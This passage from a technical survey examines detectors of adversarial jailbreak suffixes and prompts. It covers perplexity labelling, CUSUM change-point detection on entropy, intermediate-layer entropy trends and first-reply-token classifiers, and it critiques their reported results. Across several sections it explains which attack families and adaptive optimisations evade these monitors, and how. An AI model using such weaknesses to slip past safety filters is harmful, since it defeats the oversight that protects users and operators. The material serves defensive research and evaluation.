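After the last token, the algorithm picks the lower-scoring of the two labelings and traces its choices back to the first token. The running time is proportional to the length of the prompt. The first token has no context, so its surprisal is almost always high. Hu and colleagues therefore give it the same score under either label, so that its label depends only on the second token.

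A second version of the method gives probabilities instead of hard labels. It assigns each labelling a probability proportional to the exponential of minus its cost, then sums over the labellings in a similar forward and backward pass. This gives the probability that each token is adversarial and the probability that the prompt contains no adversarial tokens. For one harmful request, the probability of no adversarial tokens was 0.99997 without a suffix and about $10^{-27}$ with one. Such an extreme value shouldn't be read as a real error rate, because it depends on the assumption that all text comes either from GPT-2 or from a random draw, and much innocent text fits neither.

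Hu and colleagues tested the method on 107 requests with GCG suffixes and 107 plain requests, using the smallest GPT-2 model, $\lambda = 20$ and $\mu = -1$. Both versions of the method classified all 214 prompts correctly. The hard-label version found 98% of the adversarial tokens, and 89% of the tokens it labelled adversarial were adversarial. Larger scoring models located the suffix more precisely, and with Llama-2-7B both figures were above 99%. These results are probably somewhat optimistic, because Hu and colleagues tuned $\lambda$ and $\mu$ for each model to maximize the overlap between the labelled and the true suffix.

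The perfect score for whole prompts is weaker evidence than it seems. Jain and colleagues' simple filters had also caught nearly every GCG suffix added to a short request. The harmless prompts were even easier to classify because they were all plain requests from the same source as the attacks, with no program code, foreign languages or one-word messages. Even for such requests, zero false alarms in 107 prompts is statistically compatible with a true false-alarm rate of almost 3%. The penalty for changing labels would do little to prevent false alarms on code or on text in a language that GPT-2 predicts poorly, because these are also continuous runs of surprising tokens.

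The method also locates the suspicious part of the prompt, so an operator could show that part to a reviewer, or remove it and let the model answer the rest. It depends on the attack being improbable and continuous. Hu and colleagues, who presented the work at an ICLR workshop in 2025, developed it for suffixes with both properties. If a suffix is fluent enough that few of its tokens exceed $\tau$, the total reduction in the objective from flagging it never reaches $\lambda$.

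### Surprisal relative to entropy

So far, every method treats 7 nats as equally suspicious wherever they occur, even at a position where many tokens were about equally likely. The replication that traced Alon and Kamfonas's length pattern to averaging also proposed a correction for this, which is to subtract the entropy at the same position and divide by the logarithm of the vocabulary size:

$$e_t = \frac{s_t - H_t}{\ln |V|}.$$

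The numerator is the excess surprisal. In the two examples from the first section, it is zero for the surname picked from a thousand and 4.05 nats for the unlikely token that appeared when the model was 90% sure of another. Excess surprisal therefore ranks the two tokens in the opposite order from raw surprisal. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, whose logarithm is 10.8, so $e_t$ is 0.37 for the second token. Dividing by this logarithm only changes the scale, so it doesn't affect the ranking of tokens scored by a single model.

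In the replication, the surprisal of normal text under GPT-2 tended to rise and fall with entropy, so $e_t$ stayed near 0. Tokens in a GCG suffix often had values between 0.5 and 1, meaning their surprisal was 5 to 11 nats above the entropy. Many of these tokens appeared at positions where entropy was fairly low.

This result was exploratory. The replication, which used only GPT-2, showed the values for examples and compared their ranges. It didn't set a threshold, count false alarms or compare the measure with plain surprisal on a benchmark. An easy test would be to replace $s_t$ with $s_t - H_t$ in a windowed filter and compare how many attacks the two versions catch at the same false-positive rate.

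Two papers use similar quantities but don't test them as a way to detect attacks. *Adaptive Pre-training Data Detection for Large Language Models via Surprising Tokens* (2024) tries to determine whether a text was in a model's training data. It selects the positions where entropy is low and the actual token is improbable, and looks at the probabilities there, rather than subtracting entropy. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) studies whether models recognize their own text, and includes surprisal minus entropy among the quantities it looks for in their internal activations.

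Subtracting entropy may not always help, because it can also remove part of the signal. After several tokens of gibberish, a model may become less sure of what comes next, and Alshaalan and Rodrigues look for this rise in entropy. If surprisal goes from 3 to 9 nats when the suffix begins while entropy goes from 3 to 5, raw surprisal rises by 6 nats but the excess rises by only 4. Subtracting entropy helps if it removes more of the variation in innocent text than it removes of the signal. For fluent suffixes, which have low surprisal, the rise in entropy may be most of the signal.

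## Detecting a change point in the token stream

A windowed filter checks each stretch of text separately, so it may miss a fluent suffix that makes every token only slightly less predictable, even if the change lasts for fifty tokens. Factories have a similar problem with machines that drift slightly out of adjustment. In 1954, the statistician E. S. Page proposed adding up small deviations from the normal level and raising an alarm when the total gets too large. This running total, called the cumulative sum or CUSUM, is a classic tool for change-point detection, which is the task of noticing as quickly as possible that a stream of data has started to follow a different distribution.

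CPD Online (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, ICML 2026) uses a CUSUM to look for a lasting rise in the model's entropy within a single prompt.

### How CPD Online works

The system prompt supplies the baseline, because it stays the same throughout a deployment. CPD Online takes the model's entropy at every token of the system prompt and computes a typical value and a spread:

$$\hat\mu = \operatorname{median}(H_i^{\text{sys}}), \qquad \hat\sigma = 1.4826 \cdot \operatorname{median}\left(|H_i^{\text{sys}} - \hat\mu|\right).$$

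The constant 1.4826 makes the spread equal to the standard deviation if the values follow a normal distribution. A few extreme tokens hardly affect medians. For example, if five tokens have entropies of 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 9 nats, the median is 1.5 and the spread is 0.74, while the mean is 2.8 and the standard deviation is 3.5. A user token at 3 nats is then about two spreads above the median, but only 0.06 standard deviations above the mean.

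Each token in the user's message gets a standardized entropy, $Z_t = (H_t - \hat\mu)/\hat\sigma$, which updates the running sum:

$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + Z_t - k), \qquad W_0 = 0.$$

The detector subtracts a fixed slack $k$ at every token. Alshaalan and Rodrigues set $k$ to zero in their main experiments. The detector raises an alarm when $W_t$ reaches a threshold $h$. Resetting the sum to zero whenever it would turn negative prevents a long predictable passage from building up a negative total that a later attack would first have to cancel.

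After an alarm, the detector goes back to the last token at which the sum was zero and takes the next token as the start of the suffix. Suppose that $k = 0$, $h = 4$ and the message has seven tokens:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standardized entropy $Z_t$ | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Running sum $W_t$ | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 4.7 |

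The alarm comes at token 7, even though the highest token is only 1.4 spreads above the baseline. The clear rise starts at token 4, but the estimated onset is token 3 because that token was also slightly above the baseline, so the sum didn't return to zero there.

### Results on fluent suffixes

The benchmark contains 1,012 attacks from five families. Only 200 come from GCG, the search algorithm that usually produces gibberish. Another 200 come from AutoDAN, which writes a suffix from left to right and weighs readability at every token, and 312 come from AdvPrompter, a language model trained to write suffixes. The rest are 100 attacks from BEAST, which keeps several promising continuations at each step, and 200 from AutoDAN-HGA, which recombines successful prompts with a genetic algorithm.

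Alshaalan and Rodrigues compared these with 1,012 ordinary prompts per model, matched in perplexity to the fluent attacks. Half of the ordinary prompts were multilingual questions and half were general instructions. They tuned each threshold for the best F1 on 80% of the data and tested it on the rest.

| Model | F1, CPD Online | F1, best window | AUROC, CPD Online | AUROC, best window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
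| Llama-2-7B | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.85 |

CPD Online did clearly better on the two Llama models and probably on the larger Qwen. On the other three models, the difference in F1 was at most 0.03, which is smaller than the standard deviation of CPD Online's F1 across test splits (0.08 to 0.11). CPD Online also had a lower AUROC on Vicuna-7B than the best window, which was a single token.

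The detector was much better than windowed perplexity at raising alarms in the right place. On Llama-2-7B, 79.6% of the prompts it flagged were attacks with alarms only inside the suffix, and the rest were ordinary prompts. In attack prompts, it never raised an alarm before the suffix started. Windowed perplexity reached 17% to 46%.

The high threshold may explain part of this advantage. Alshaalan and Rodrigues give a threshold of 43.9 for Llama-2-7B, so a 15-token request would have to average almost three spreads above the baseline to set off an alarm before the suffix begins. Early alarms would be more likely if a page of ordinary text came before the suffix.

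These percentages also describe only where the alarm went off, not how accurately the detector estimated the onset. With $k = 0$, the estimated onset could be far too early in a long message. If the sum follows a random walk before the suffix, its last reset is on average about halfway back to the start of the message, by the arcsine law. For a suffix after 200 tokens of ordinary text, the estimate would be about 100 tokens too early on average.

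### The implied false-positive rate

One can work out how many ordinary prompts the detector flagged on Llama-2-7B from the results above. Ordinary prompts made up 20.4% of the flagged prompts, so the precision $P$ was 0.796. With an F1 of 0.82, the recall is

$$R = \frac{F_1 \cdot P}{2P - F_1} \approx 0.85.$$

Because the benchmark has as many ordinary prompts as attacks, the false-positive rate is

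$$\text{FPR} = R \cdot \frac{1-P}{P} \approx 0.22.$$

The detector caught about 85% of the attacks and flagged about 22% of the ordinary prompts. These figures are derived and slightly approximate, because the F1 score is an average over five test splits and the 20.4% comes from one overall threshold.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues found a similar result by direct measurement on a smaller, separately built collection, where CPD Online caught 84% of the attacks and flagged 29% of the ordinary prompts. When they used ordinary prompts with two and then three times the perplexity, retuning the threshold each time, the false-positive rate fell to 20% and then 18%. The rate for a 15-token perplexity window rose from 37% to 49% and then 99%. CPD Online therefore seems much less sensitive than the perplexity window to unusual but innocent text, at least of the kind in this test.

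A filter that blocks one in five innocent messages would be unusable, but the ordinary prompts in this test were deliberately hard, and tuning for F1 on a set that is half attacks favours a low threshold. With real traffic, an operator would choose a higher threshold and catch fewer attacks. Alshaalan and Rodrigues also suggest using the detector only to decide which prompts a content filter should check.

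### Attacks from unseen families

In the main test, the detector's threshold was tuned on examples of every attack family. A test in the appendix removes this advantage by tuning the threshold on all families but one and evaluating on the family left out. With five families, CPD Online's mean F1 at $k = 0$ was 0.47, against 0.48 for the best window. With pools of three and four families, it trailed by 0.02.

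Part of the drop in F1 from about 0.8 to 0.47 arises because each test contains only one family of attacks, and so fewer attacks. If the detector still caught 85% of attacks and flagged 22% of ordinary prompts, its F1 would be only 0.57 on 200 attacks and 1,012 ordinary prompts, and would average 0.56 over the five families, whose sizes differ. If each test used the full set of ordinary prompts, the remaining drop of about 0.09 reflects worse detection.

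AUROC was similar for the two methods, so CPD Online still ranked most unseen attacks above ordinary prompts. The main difficulty was setting the threshold. GCG suffixes make the sum rise abruptly, while fluent suffixes make it rise gradually and by widely varying amounts, so the best threshold for one attack family can be wrong for another.

The comparison also slightly favors windowed filters, because Alshaalan and Rodrigues report the window length that performed best for each held-out family and model, which a defender couldn't have known in advance. Still, CPD Online's lead in F1 disappeared. They conclude that the same trend holds for unseen families, but this is true only at $k = -0.5$, where CPD Online was ahead by 0.02 or 0.03. The evidence that it beats a good windowed filter on a new type of attack is therefore weak.

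### Entropy or surprisal

CPD Online differs from windowed perplexity in two ways, since it adds up deviations over time and it uses entropy instead of surprisal. To see which of these mattered, Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested all four combinations on Llama-2-7B:

| Method | F1 with surprisal | F1 with entropy |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Highest single token | 0.73 | 0.70 |

Accumulation improved F1 by 0.14 for surprisal and 0.12 for entropy. Switching from surprisal to entropy made the results worse with either method. The best surprisal window of any length reached only 0.74 on this model, so the comparison with single tokens doesn't exaggerate the benefit of accumulation. The test doesn't show whether a longer window would have reduced the gap for entropy.

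This is perhaps the paper's most useful result for anyone building a detector, because it suggests that a CUSUM on plain surprisal would beat the entropy version that Alshaalan and Rodrigues use everywhere else. They kept entropy because, they say, it allows a baseline from the system prompt and surprisal doesn't. It isn't obvious why surprisal wouldn't, since the model also gives every system prompt token a surprisal, and one could take the median and spread of those values in the same way. The result comes from a single model, so it would be worth repeating on the other five.

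Surprisal might do better because it registers an odd token immediately, while entropy reacts only afterwards, if at all.

### Long texts

With $k = 0$, the sum has no downward drift in ordinary text. If the standardized values are independent noise with a mean of zero, the sum rises as often as it falls, and the reset keeps it from going below zero. Over a long text, it will therefore reach high values by chance.

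Finch (2018), in *How Far Might We Walk at Random?*, gives the expected maximum of such a sum after $n$ steps of plus or minus one:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{t \le n} W_t\right] \approx \sqrt{\frac{\pi n}{2}} \approx 1.25\sqrt{n}.$$

For long texts, the same approximation holds for other independent noise with a standard deviation of one. The expected maximum is about 12.5 for 100 tokens, 40 for 1,000 and 125 for 10,000. It reaches the Llama-2-7B threshold of 43.9 at about 1,230 tokens, or roughly 900 English words. A detector with a threshold set on short prompts will therefore fire on long conversations, or on a long document pasted into a single message, even if nothing in the text changes.

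Real token streams are probably worse than this, because neighbouring tokens tend to have similar entropies. If the correlation between neighbours is 0.5 and fades geometrically with distance, the variance of the sum triples and the expected maximum reaches 43.9 after about 410 tokens. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, reports that a CUSUM chart with a positive slack, designed to run for 200 observations on average before a false alarm, lasted only 38 when the correlation was 0.5.

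The baseline can also be wrong for the user's text. In the same course, Bourazas calculates that doubling the standard deviation without changing the mean cuts the time to an alarm from 200 observations to about 15. A user who mixes prose, code and tables could set off an alarm just because their text varies more than the system prompt does.

Centring on the median can also push the sum upwards, even on text that perfectly resembles the system prompt, if a few positions have very high entropy and raise the mean above the median. In the five-token example, this would add 1.75 per token. The effect must be much smaller on the benchmark, where the sum usually kept returning to zero on ordinary prompts.

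The standard way to handle correlation is to predict each value from the earlier ones and run the CUSUM on the prediction errors. Excess surprisal (surprisal minus entropy) would be a natural choice for the error, because its expected value is zero at every position in text sampled from the model itself, whatever came before. But with a mean of exactly zero, the sum can again wander far from zero by chance. *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026) tested a related monitor, which sums excess surprisal without the reset, on artificial token streams. The monitor raised an alarm on 63% of the healthy streams and caught only 42% of those in which the model was stuck in a confident loop. The streams were built to illustrate the problem, so these aren't error rates for real text.

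### What a positive slack changes

If $k$ is above zero, the sum tends to drift downward in ordinary text, so its maximum grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. *Elements related to the largest complete excursion of a reflected BM* (2014) explains that biologists rely on this slow growth when they use the same kind of sum to search DNA for unusual stretches. They call the maximum the local score.

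Bourazas gives an approximation for the average number of observations before a false alarm:

$$\text{ARL}_0 \approx \frac{e^{2kb} - 2kb - 1}{2k^2}, \qquad b = h + 1.166.$$

As $k$ approaches zero, this becomes $b^2$, or about 2,000 tokens with a threshold of 43.9. This is longer than the 1,230 above because it is an average, and some texts go a very long time without an alarm. With $k = 0.1$ and the same threshold, the average wait is about 410,000 tokens. The formula assumes independent, normally distributed values, so real gains would be smaller, but even a little slack should help a lot with long texts.

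The slack also slows detection because it reduces the signal too. If a suffix raises the mean by $\delta$ spreads, the sum grows by $\delta - k$ per token, and a suffix with $\delta$ below $k$ may never set off an alarm. But a positive slack allows a much lower threshold. For a shift of one spread, the best choice is $k = 0.5$, half the shift. With one false alarm per 1,000 tokens on average, this detects the shift after about 10 tokens, compared with 31 for $k = 0$. Many suffixes are only 20 tokens long, so with $k = 0$ the alarm might never come.

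In practice, however, Alshaalan and Rodrigues found that raising the slack $k$ to 0.5 lowered F1 on all six models, even after they retuned the threshold. On Vicuna-13B, F1 fell from 0.80 to 0.70, well below that of the best window. A slack of −0.5 gave the best results, with F1 between 0.81 and 0.86.

One plausible reason is that fluent suffixes raise entropy by less than half a spread, so $k = 0.5$ cancels the signal. Another is prompt length. With $k = -0.5$, the sum gains half a point per token even on ordinary text, so a 100-token prompt scores about 50 from length alone. The benchmark matches attacks and ordinary prompts by perplexity but not by length. If the attacks are longer, which is likely for a request with a suffix attached, a negative slack would improve detection simply by giving longer prompts higher scores. Even at $k = 0$ the score grows with length, so length could also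 explain some of the main result. A simple control would be to rank the prompts by length alone and measure the AUROC.

The setting that did best on short prompts is the worst for long texts. An operator could avoid some of the problem by restarting the sum with every message, but then a small rise that continues from one message to the next would no longer accumulate. *Breaking the Assumptions* instead runs a CUSUM over harmfulness scores, one for each conversation turn.

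### Why the optimality theorem doesn't apply

CUSUM has a strong mathematical guarantee behind it, and it would be easy to assume that CPD Online inherits this. Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues (2025), in *Change, dependence, and discovery*, set out the conditions. The observations are independent and come from a known distribution $f_0$ before the change and another known distribution $f_1$ after it. At every step, the sum adds the log-likelihood ratio

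$$\ell_t = \ln\frac{f_1(x_t)}{f_0(x_t)}.$$

Moustakides proved in 1986 that no rule with the same average time to a false alarm has a shorter worst-case delay than a CUSUM of the log-likelihood ratio $\ell_t$. Before the change, $\ell_t$ is negative on average, which pulls the sum down. For normally distributed data whose mean shifts by $\delta$, this is equivalent to a CUSUM that subtracts $k = \delta/2$ at each step, so $k = 0$ would be right only for a shift of size zero.

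Entropy isn't a log-likelihood ratio, and successive tokens depend on each other. Alshaalan and Rodrigues acknowledge both points and claim no guarantee for the delay or the false-alarm rate. Dependence alone need not be a problem, because Lai showed in 1998 that CUSUM remains nearly optimal for many kinds of dependent data as false alarms become rare, as Tartakovsky and colleagues explain. But Lai's result still requires the likelihood ratio, with each probability conditional on the earlier data. *Generalized Stochastic Approximation of the Log-Likelihood Ratio for Robust Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2026) also notes that the classical theorems require this ratio. It develops a substitute but claims no optimality for its own rules.

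A language model does supply half of the ratio. If it describes ordinary text well, then $\ln f_0$ is minus the surprisal, and

$$\ell_t = s_t - s'_t,$$

where $s'_t$ is the token's surprisal under a model of attack text. Hu and colleagues' token-labelling method uses a very crude model of this kind, in which every one of $M$ tokens is equally likely. This gives $\ell_t = s_t - \ln M$, which is reasonable for gibberish and useless for fluent suffixes. A better candidate for fluent suffixes might be AdvPrompter, since it is itself a language model and assigns a probability to every token it could write. A defender with a copy could score each prompt under both models and add up the differences. This would probably work best on AdvPrompter's own suffixes, and an attacker could switch to another generator.

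## Uncertainty inside the model and in its first reply tokens

Perplexity filters and CPD Online rely on the probabilities that the model's last layer produces as it processes the user's text. The same computation also produces rougher predictions in earlier layers and, at the end of the prompt, probabilities for the first token of the reply. A detector can use both with little extra computation. These signals might help detect fluent jailbreaks, because they depend on how the model processes a request and not just on how probable its wording is.

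### Entropy trends in the middle layers

A language model passes every token through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-3.1-8B. Each layer receives a list of several thousand numbers, called the hidden state, and adds an update to it. After the last layer, a matrix converts the hidden state into the token scores that go into softmax. The logit lens applies the same matrix early, to the hidden state of a middle layer:

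$$p_t^{(\ell)} = \operatorname{softmax}\left(W_U h_t^{(\ell)}\right),$$

where $h_t^{(\ell)}$ is the hidden state at position $t$ after layer $\ell$ and $W_U$ is the matrix. This gives a provisional distribution for the next token, and one can compute its entropy as usual. The distribution may be distorted, because training fits the matrix to the hidden states of the last layer only.

In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko and colleagues compute this entropy at eight depths for every token of a prompt, then measure whether it tends to rise or fall as the prompt goes on. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs of positions in which entropy rises minus the number in which it falls, divided by the total number of pairs. Spearman's rho is the correlation between the ranks of the entropies and their positions. Monotonicity, as the main text defines it, is the share of steps between neighbouring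 tokens that go in the direction typical of harmful prompts.

Suppose the entropies are 4.0, 3.5, 3.8, 2.9 and 2.5 nats. Nine of the ten pairs fall and one rises, so tau is −0.8. Rho is −0.9. Three of the four steps go down, so monotonicity is 0.75 if entropy typically falls for harmful prompts.

The main test compares harmful requests from AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT with ordinary prompts from UltraChat and the benign part of WildJailbreak. A second test replaces the ordinary prompts with harmless JailbreakBench prompts that resemble harmful requests. The table gives the average AUROC at about 69% of the model's depth, where the signals were strongest on average.

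| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-7b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy trend typical of harmful prompts | falling | falling | rising |
| Monotonicity, ordinary prompts | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Kendall's tau, ordinary prompts | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Monotonicity, harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Kendall's tau, harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.32 |

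The AUROC of 0.94 is impressive, but it is weak evidence that the signal detects jailbreaks. The harmful collections consist largely of requests that state their purpose openly, and Nikolenko and colleagues did not check whether the models complied. Two of the three models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-7b, are base versions with no refusal training for a jailbreak to bypass, so their signal can't reflect a conflict between the request and safety training.

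Another weakness is that a defender has to estimate the direction of the trend for each model from labelled examples, even though the method needs no training in the usual sense. Further fine-tuning could change that direction.

### Topic, style and length

The second test suggests that the measures respond to something other than harm. The harmless JailbreakBench prompts include requests to write a fictional biography of an identity thief and to explain how to dispose of hazardous medical waste. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that such prompts share topics and phrasing with harmful ones, so the two groups overlap.

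Overlap alone can't explain this, because it would only lower AUROC to 0.5. Against StrongREJECT, monotonicity had an AUROC of 0.09 on Llama and 0.12 on Qwen, which means that in about nine of every ten pairs of a harmless and a harmful prompt, the harmless one was scored as more harmful.

Classifiers trained on hidden states have a similar problem. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested them on "cleaned" prompts, which keep the form of a malicious prompt without the malicious content. One classifier labeled 100% of the original AdvBench prompts correctly but only 27.5% of the cleaned ones. The paper concludes that such classifiers learn instructional patterns and trigger words. If all the harmful examples contain "write a tutorial on" and the ordinary ones don't, a detector can score well without representing harm.

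Length could be an even simpler explanation for the entropy trends. The main text of *What Intermediate Layers Know* defines monotonicity as the share of steps in which entropy rises, but the appendix defines it as the share of all movement in entropy that is upward. The published scores fit the appendix definition. One example prompt's tau and rho are only possible with 11 entropy values, which means 10 steps. A share of 10 steps has to be a multiple of 0.1, but the prompt's monotonicity is 0.297.

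If $U$ is the sum of all rises in entropy and $D$ the sum of all falls, the appendix version is

$$\frac{U}{U+D} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{H_{\text{last}} - H_{\text{first}}}{2(U+D)}.$$

The numerator on the right depends only on the first and last tokens, while $U + D$ grows with every token in between. Suppose entropy falls from 8 to 4 nats over a prompt and the average absolute change per step is 2 nats. The score is 0.40 for a prompt with 10 steps and 0.49 for one with 100. On a model where low scores count as harmful, short prompts will look harmful regardless of their content.

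AdvBench requests and harmless JailbreakBench prompts are both typically a single sentence. If the UltraChat and WildJailbreak prompts are longer, length alone could produce a high AUROC in the first test and the collapse in the second. Length could also explain why the direction differs between models, because short prompts would have extreme scores in whichever direction entropy usually moves at that layer. Tau and rho would have the same problem if most of the movement happens in the first few tokens.

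Some of the paper's other measurements also point this way. On Llama, the highest entropy at any token in the first layer had an average AUROC of 0.93, almost as good as monotonicity at 69% depth. The first layer has hardly begun to combine information from different tokens, but the maximum tends to rise with the number of tokens. Average entropy at the last layer reached 0.91 on Llama and 0.92 on Qwen, so the middle layers added little on these two models. Nikolenko and colleagues leave comparisons with length, topic and perplexity to future work. As with CPD Online, ranking the prompts by length alone would be a quick first check.

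### Confidence in the first reply token

Reply-side detectors examine how the model is about to answer once it has read the whole prompt. In *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025) use only the probability of the most likely first token, which they call the model's confidence, and flag the prompt if it is below a threshold. Low confidence means that even the most likely token has high surprisal.

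The main reason to expect lower confidence after a jailbreak is that safety training and the attack favour different opening words. After an ordinary question, the model might give "The" a probability of 0.9. After a jailbreak, it might give 0.5 to "Sure" and 0.4 to "I", the start of "I'm sorry". Chen and colleagues also suggest that jailbreaks draw attention away from the rest of the prompt, and that encoded or strange prompts are unlike the training data. These explanations are hypotheses, but the researchers found that instructions placed before a prompt influenced the first token less when the prompt was a jailbreak.

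They make two adjustments to increase the difference. The first puts a sentence such as "You are a good Assistant" before the user's message, which should raise confidence mainly on ordinary prompts. The second divides the scores by a constant, the temperature, before the softmax. This can change which of two prompts has the higher confidence. Suppose one prompt gives three tokens scores of 10, 9 and 1, and another gives them 10, 8 and 8. The top probabilities are 0.73 and 0.79. At a temperature of 2, they become 0.62 and 0.58, because the second prompt has more tokens with scores close to the highest.

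The attacks included GCG, which produces gibberish suffixes, and AutoDAN, which uses a genetic algorithm to produce role-play prompts. A different method, also called AutoDAN, writes a suffix from left to right. The attacks also included Cipher, which has the model converse in coded messages, and PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting the request until the target complies.

| Attack | Llama-2-7B, attacks caught | Llama-2-7B, ordinary prompts flagged | Vicuna-7B, attacks caught | Vicuna-7B, ordinary prompts flagged |
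|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 99% | 2% | 62% | 28% |
| AutoDAN | 93% | 13% | 68% | 23% |
| Cipher | 98% | 4% | 84% | 20% |
| PAIR | 97% | 5% | 87% | 15% |

The Cipher result improves on perplexity filters. Cipher prompts follow a fixed format and have lower perplexity than ordinary prompts, so the perplexity filter ranked almost all of them as less suspicious than ordinary prompts, with an AUROC of 0.007 on Llama-2-7B. The perplexity filter was much better for GCG on Vicuna, where it caught 97% of the attacks and flagged 4% of ordinary prompts.

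The Vicuna results also show that the basic theory is incomplete. Without the added sentence, first-token confidence had an AUROC of 0.03 on GCG and 0.17 on AutoDAN, so jailbroken replies usually began with *more* confidence than ordinary ones. This is probably because both attacks search for a prompt that makes an opening such as "Sure, here is" as probable as possible, and Vicuna has had little safety training that would keep a refusal likely. Reversing the rule to flag high confidence would fail on Cipher prompts, which lowered Vicuna's confidence (AUROC 0.80 in the original direction).

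Most of this reversal comes from the added sentence, which alone raised the AUROC for AutoDAN on Vicuna-7B from 0.16 to 0.79. Chen and colleagues then replaced the sentence with trained vectors that lower confidence on jailbreaks and raise it on ordinary prompts, which makes the detector a trained classifier whose output is read from the first token. With these vectors, the AUROC reached 0.997, and 0.93 on Cipher, which was not in the training data.

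They also tested an adaptive attack that optimized its suffix with the added sentence in place. On Vicuna-7B, the detector's AUROC fell to 0.48, no better than chance. Suffixes optimized the same way on other models were still easy to detect, with AUROCs of about 0.9, so the attacker seems to need access to the target model or a close copy.

### Five tokens and a trained classifier

If jailbreaks can make a reply start with either too little or too much confidence, a classifier that learns the whole pattern should detect them better than a threshold. Candogan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models*, record the surprisals of the 50 most likely tokens at each of the first five positions of the reply. They feed these 250 numbers into a support vector machine, a classifier that learns a curved boundary between two groups of examples.

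Candogan and colleagues give two reasons why the pattern should differ. Ordinary prompts usually leave one or two likely first tokens, while attacks leave more, which raises entropy. They also derive that an attack algorithm optimizing for one target token raises that token's score and lowers all the others. Alone, this effect would make the reply more confident, as it did on Vicuna in the other study. They present the derivation as intuition, not a full explanation.

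Llama Guard had judged every attack prompt successful against the model being tested, so the detection rates exclude failed attacks. On Llama-2-7B, the classifier caught 99.75% of GCG attacks and every AutoDAN attack, and flagged at most 0.25% of ordinary prompts. On Vicuna-13B, it caught 99% of GCG, 96% of AutoDAN and 79% of PAIR attacks, but flagged about 12% of ordinary prompts. For OpenAI's models, Candogan and colleagues had only the five most likely tokens at each position and used 25 positions instead. On GPT-4, they caught 85% of attacks with 9.5% false positives, in a test with only 40 attacks.

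Both studies got better results on Llama 2 than on Vicuna, which had much less safety training. That fits the idea that the signal comes partly from a suppressed refusal. These results may not hold for current models, because many of them write out their reasoning first. Their first tokens then belong to the reasoning and may not show whether the answer will comply.

The most informative experiment trained the classifier on one type of attack and tested it on others. The results are for Vicuna. PAP is a set of requests that use persuasion techniques.

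| Attack in the test | Trained on GCG | Trained on AutoDAN | Trained on PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 98% | 0% | 34% |
| AutoDAN | 0% | 99% | 13% |
| PAIR | 5% | 0% | 83% |
| PAP | 36% | 3% | 84% |

A classifier trained on GCG attacks caught no AutoDAN attacks, which suggests that jailbreaks don't all affect the start of a reply in the same way. Training on PAIR does carry over to PAP, but those two attacks are similar, since language models write both. Candogan and colleagues therefore recommend adding examples whenever a new type of attack appears. Training the classifier takes only seconds, but someone has to notice the new attack first.

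The classifier can also mistake ordinary prompts for attacks when they are of an unfamiliar type. The Vicuna classifier flagged 67.6% of programming tasks when its training data included none. Adding 200 such tasks to the training data reduced this to 8.6%. On Llama 2, the rate was only 0.2% without any extra examples. The start of a reply evidently depends on the kind of task as well as on whether the prompt is an attack, and the classifier has to learn to distinguish the two effects.

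The classifier doesn't flag replies simply because they begin with "Sure, here is". Candogan and colleagues tested this by asking the model to begin its answers to ordinary prompts with that phrase, and the false-positive rate on Vicuna fell from 11.8% to 0.5%. The instruction made the opening very predictable, which apparently made these replies look different from the attacks in the training data.

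In a test of adaptive attacks on Llama 2, the researchers modified GCG so that it also tried to keep the reply's distribution close to the average for ordinary prompts. None of these attacks succeeded within 500 steps, whereas normal GCG usually needed 20 to 300. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because an attacker would only have to get past the classifier, and moving closer to the average isn't necessarily the way to do that. Individual ordinary prompts differed from the average by 0.03 to 0.62 on the researchers' measure, a range that includes the differences of about 0.2 to 0.5 for normal GCG attacks. A better test would optimize directly against the classifier's score, much as Chen and colleagues did with theirs.

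Output probabilities also discard information. When Candogan and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier on the last layer's hidden states, false positives on Vicuna fell from about 12% to at most 0.25%, and detection of PAIR rose from 79% to 91%. Detection of PAP fell from 84% to 64%, though on only 25 prompts. Other researchers look for directions in hidden states that correspond to refusal or to a persona. Hidden states are less useful to outsiders because commercial services don't provide them. The results on cleaned prompts also give reason to distrust a near-perfect score.

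### Using entropy to adjust the model

*TERM* tracks attention entropy throughout the reply and uses it to change how the model computes the next token. When a model processes a token, each attention head distributes a total weight of 1 over earlier tokens, which determines how much information it takes from each. Attention entropy measures how widely a head spreads this weight. TERM divides it by its maximum, so it is 1 if the weight is spread equally and 0 if it is all on one token. Attention entropy differs from next-token entropy, since a model can draw on many earlier tokens while being almost certain of the next one.

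The method first averages attention entropy at one layer over the last tokens of the prompt, which gives a baseline for that prompt. During the reply, it computes the same average over the most recent tokens and subtracts the baseline and a small margin. It divides the difference by its typical size so far and converts the result to a value $\eta_t$ between 0 and 1. A running average then smooths these values:

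$$C_t = \rho\, C_{t-1} + (1-\rho)\,\eta_t.$$

With $\rho = 0.9$ and a constant $\eta_t$ of 0.8, $C_t$ reaches 0.52 after 10 tokens and never exceeds 0.8. This avoids a problem with CPD Online, whose running sum can keep drifting upward in a long text. The drawback is that TERM gradually gives less weight to earlier deviations.

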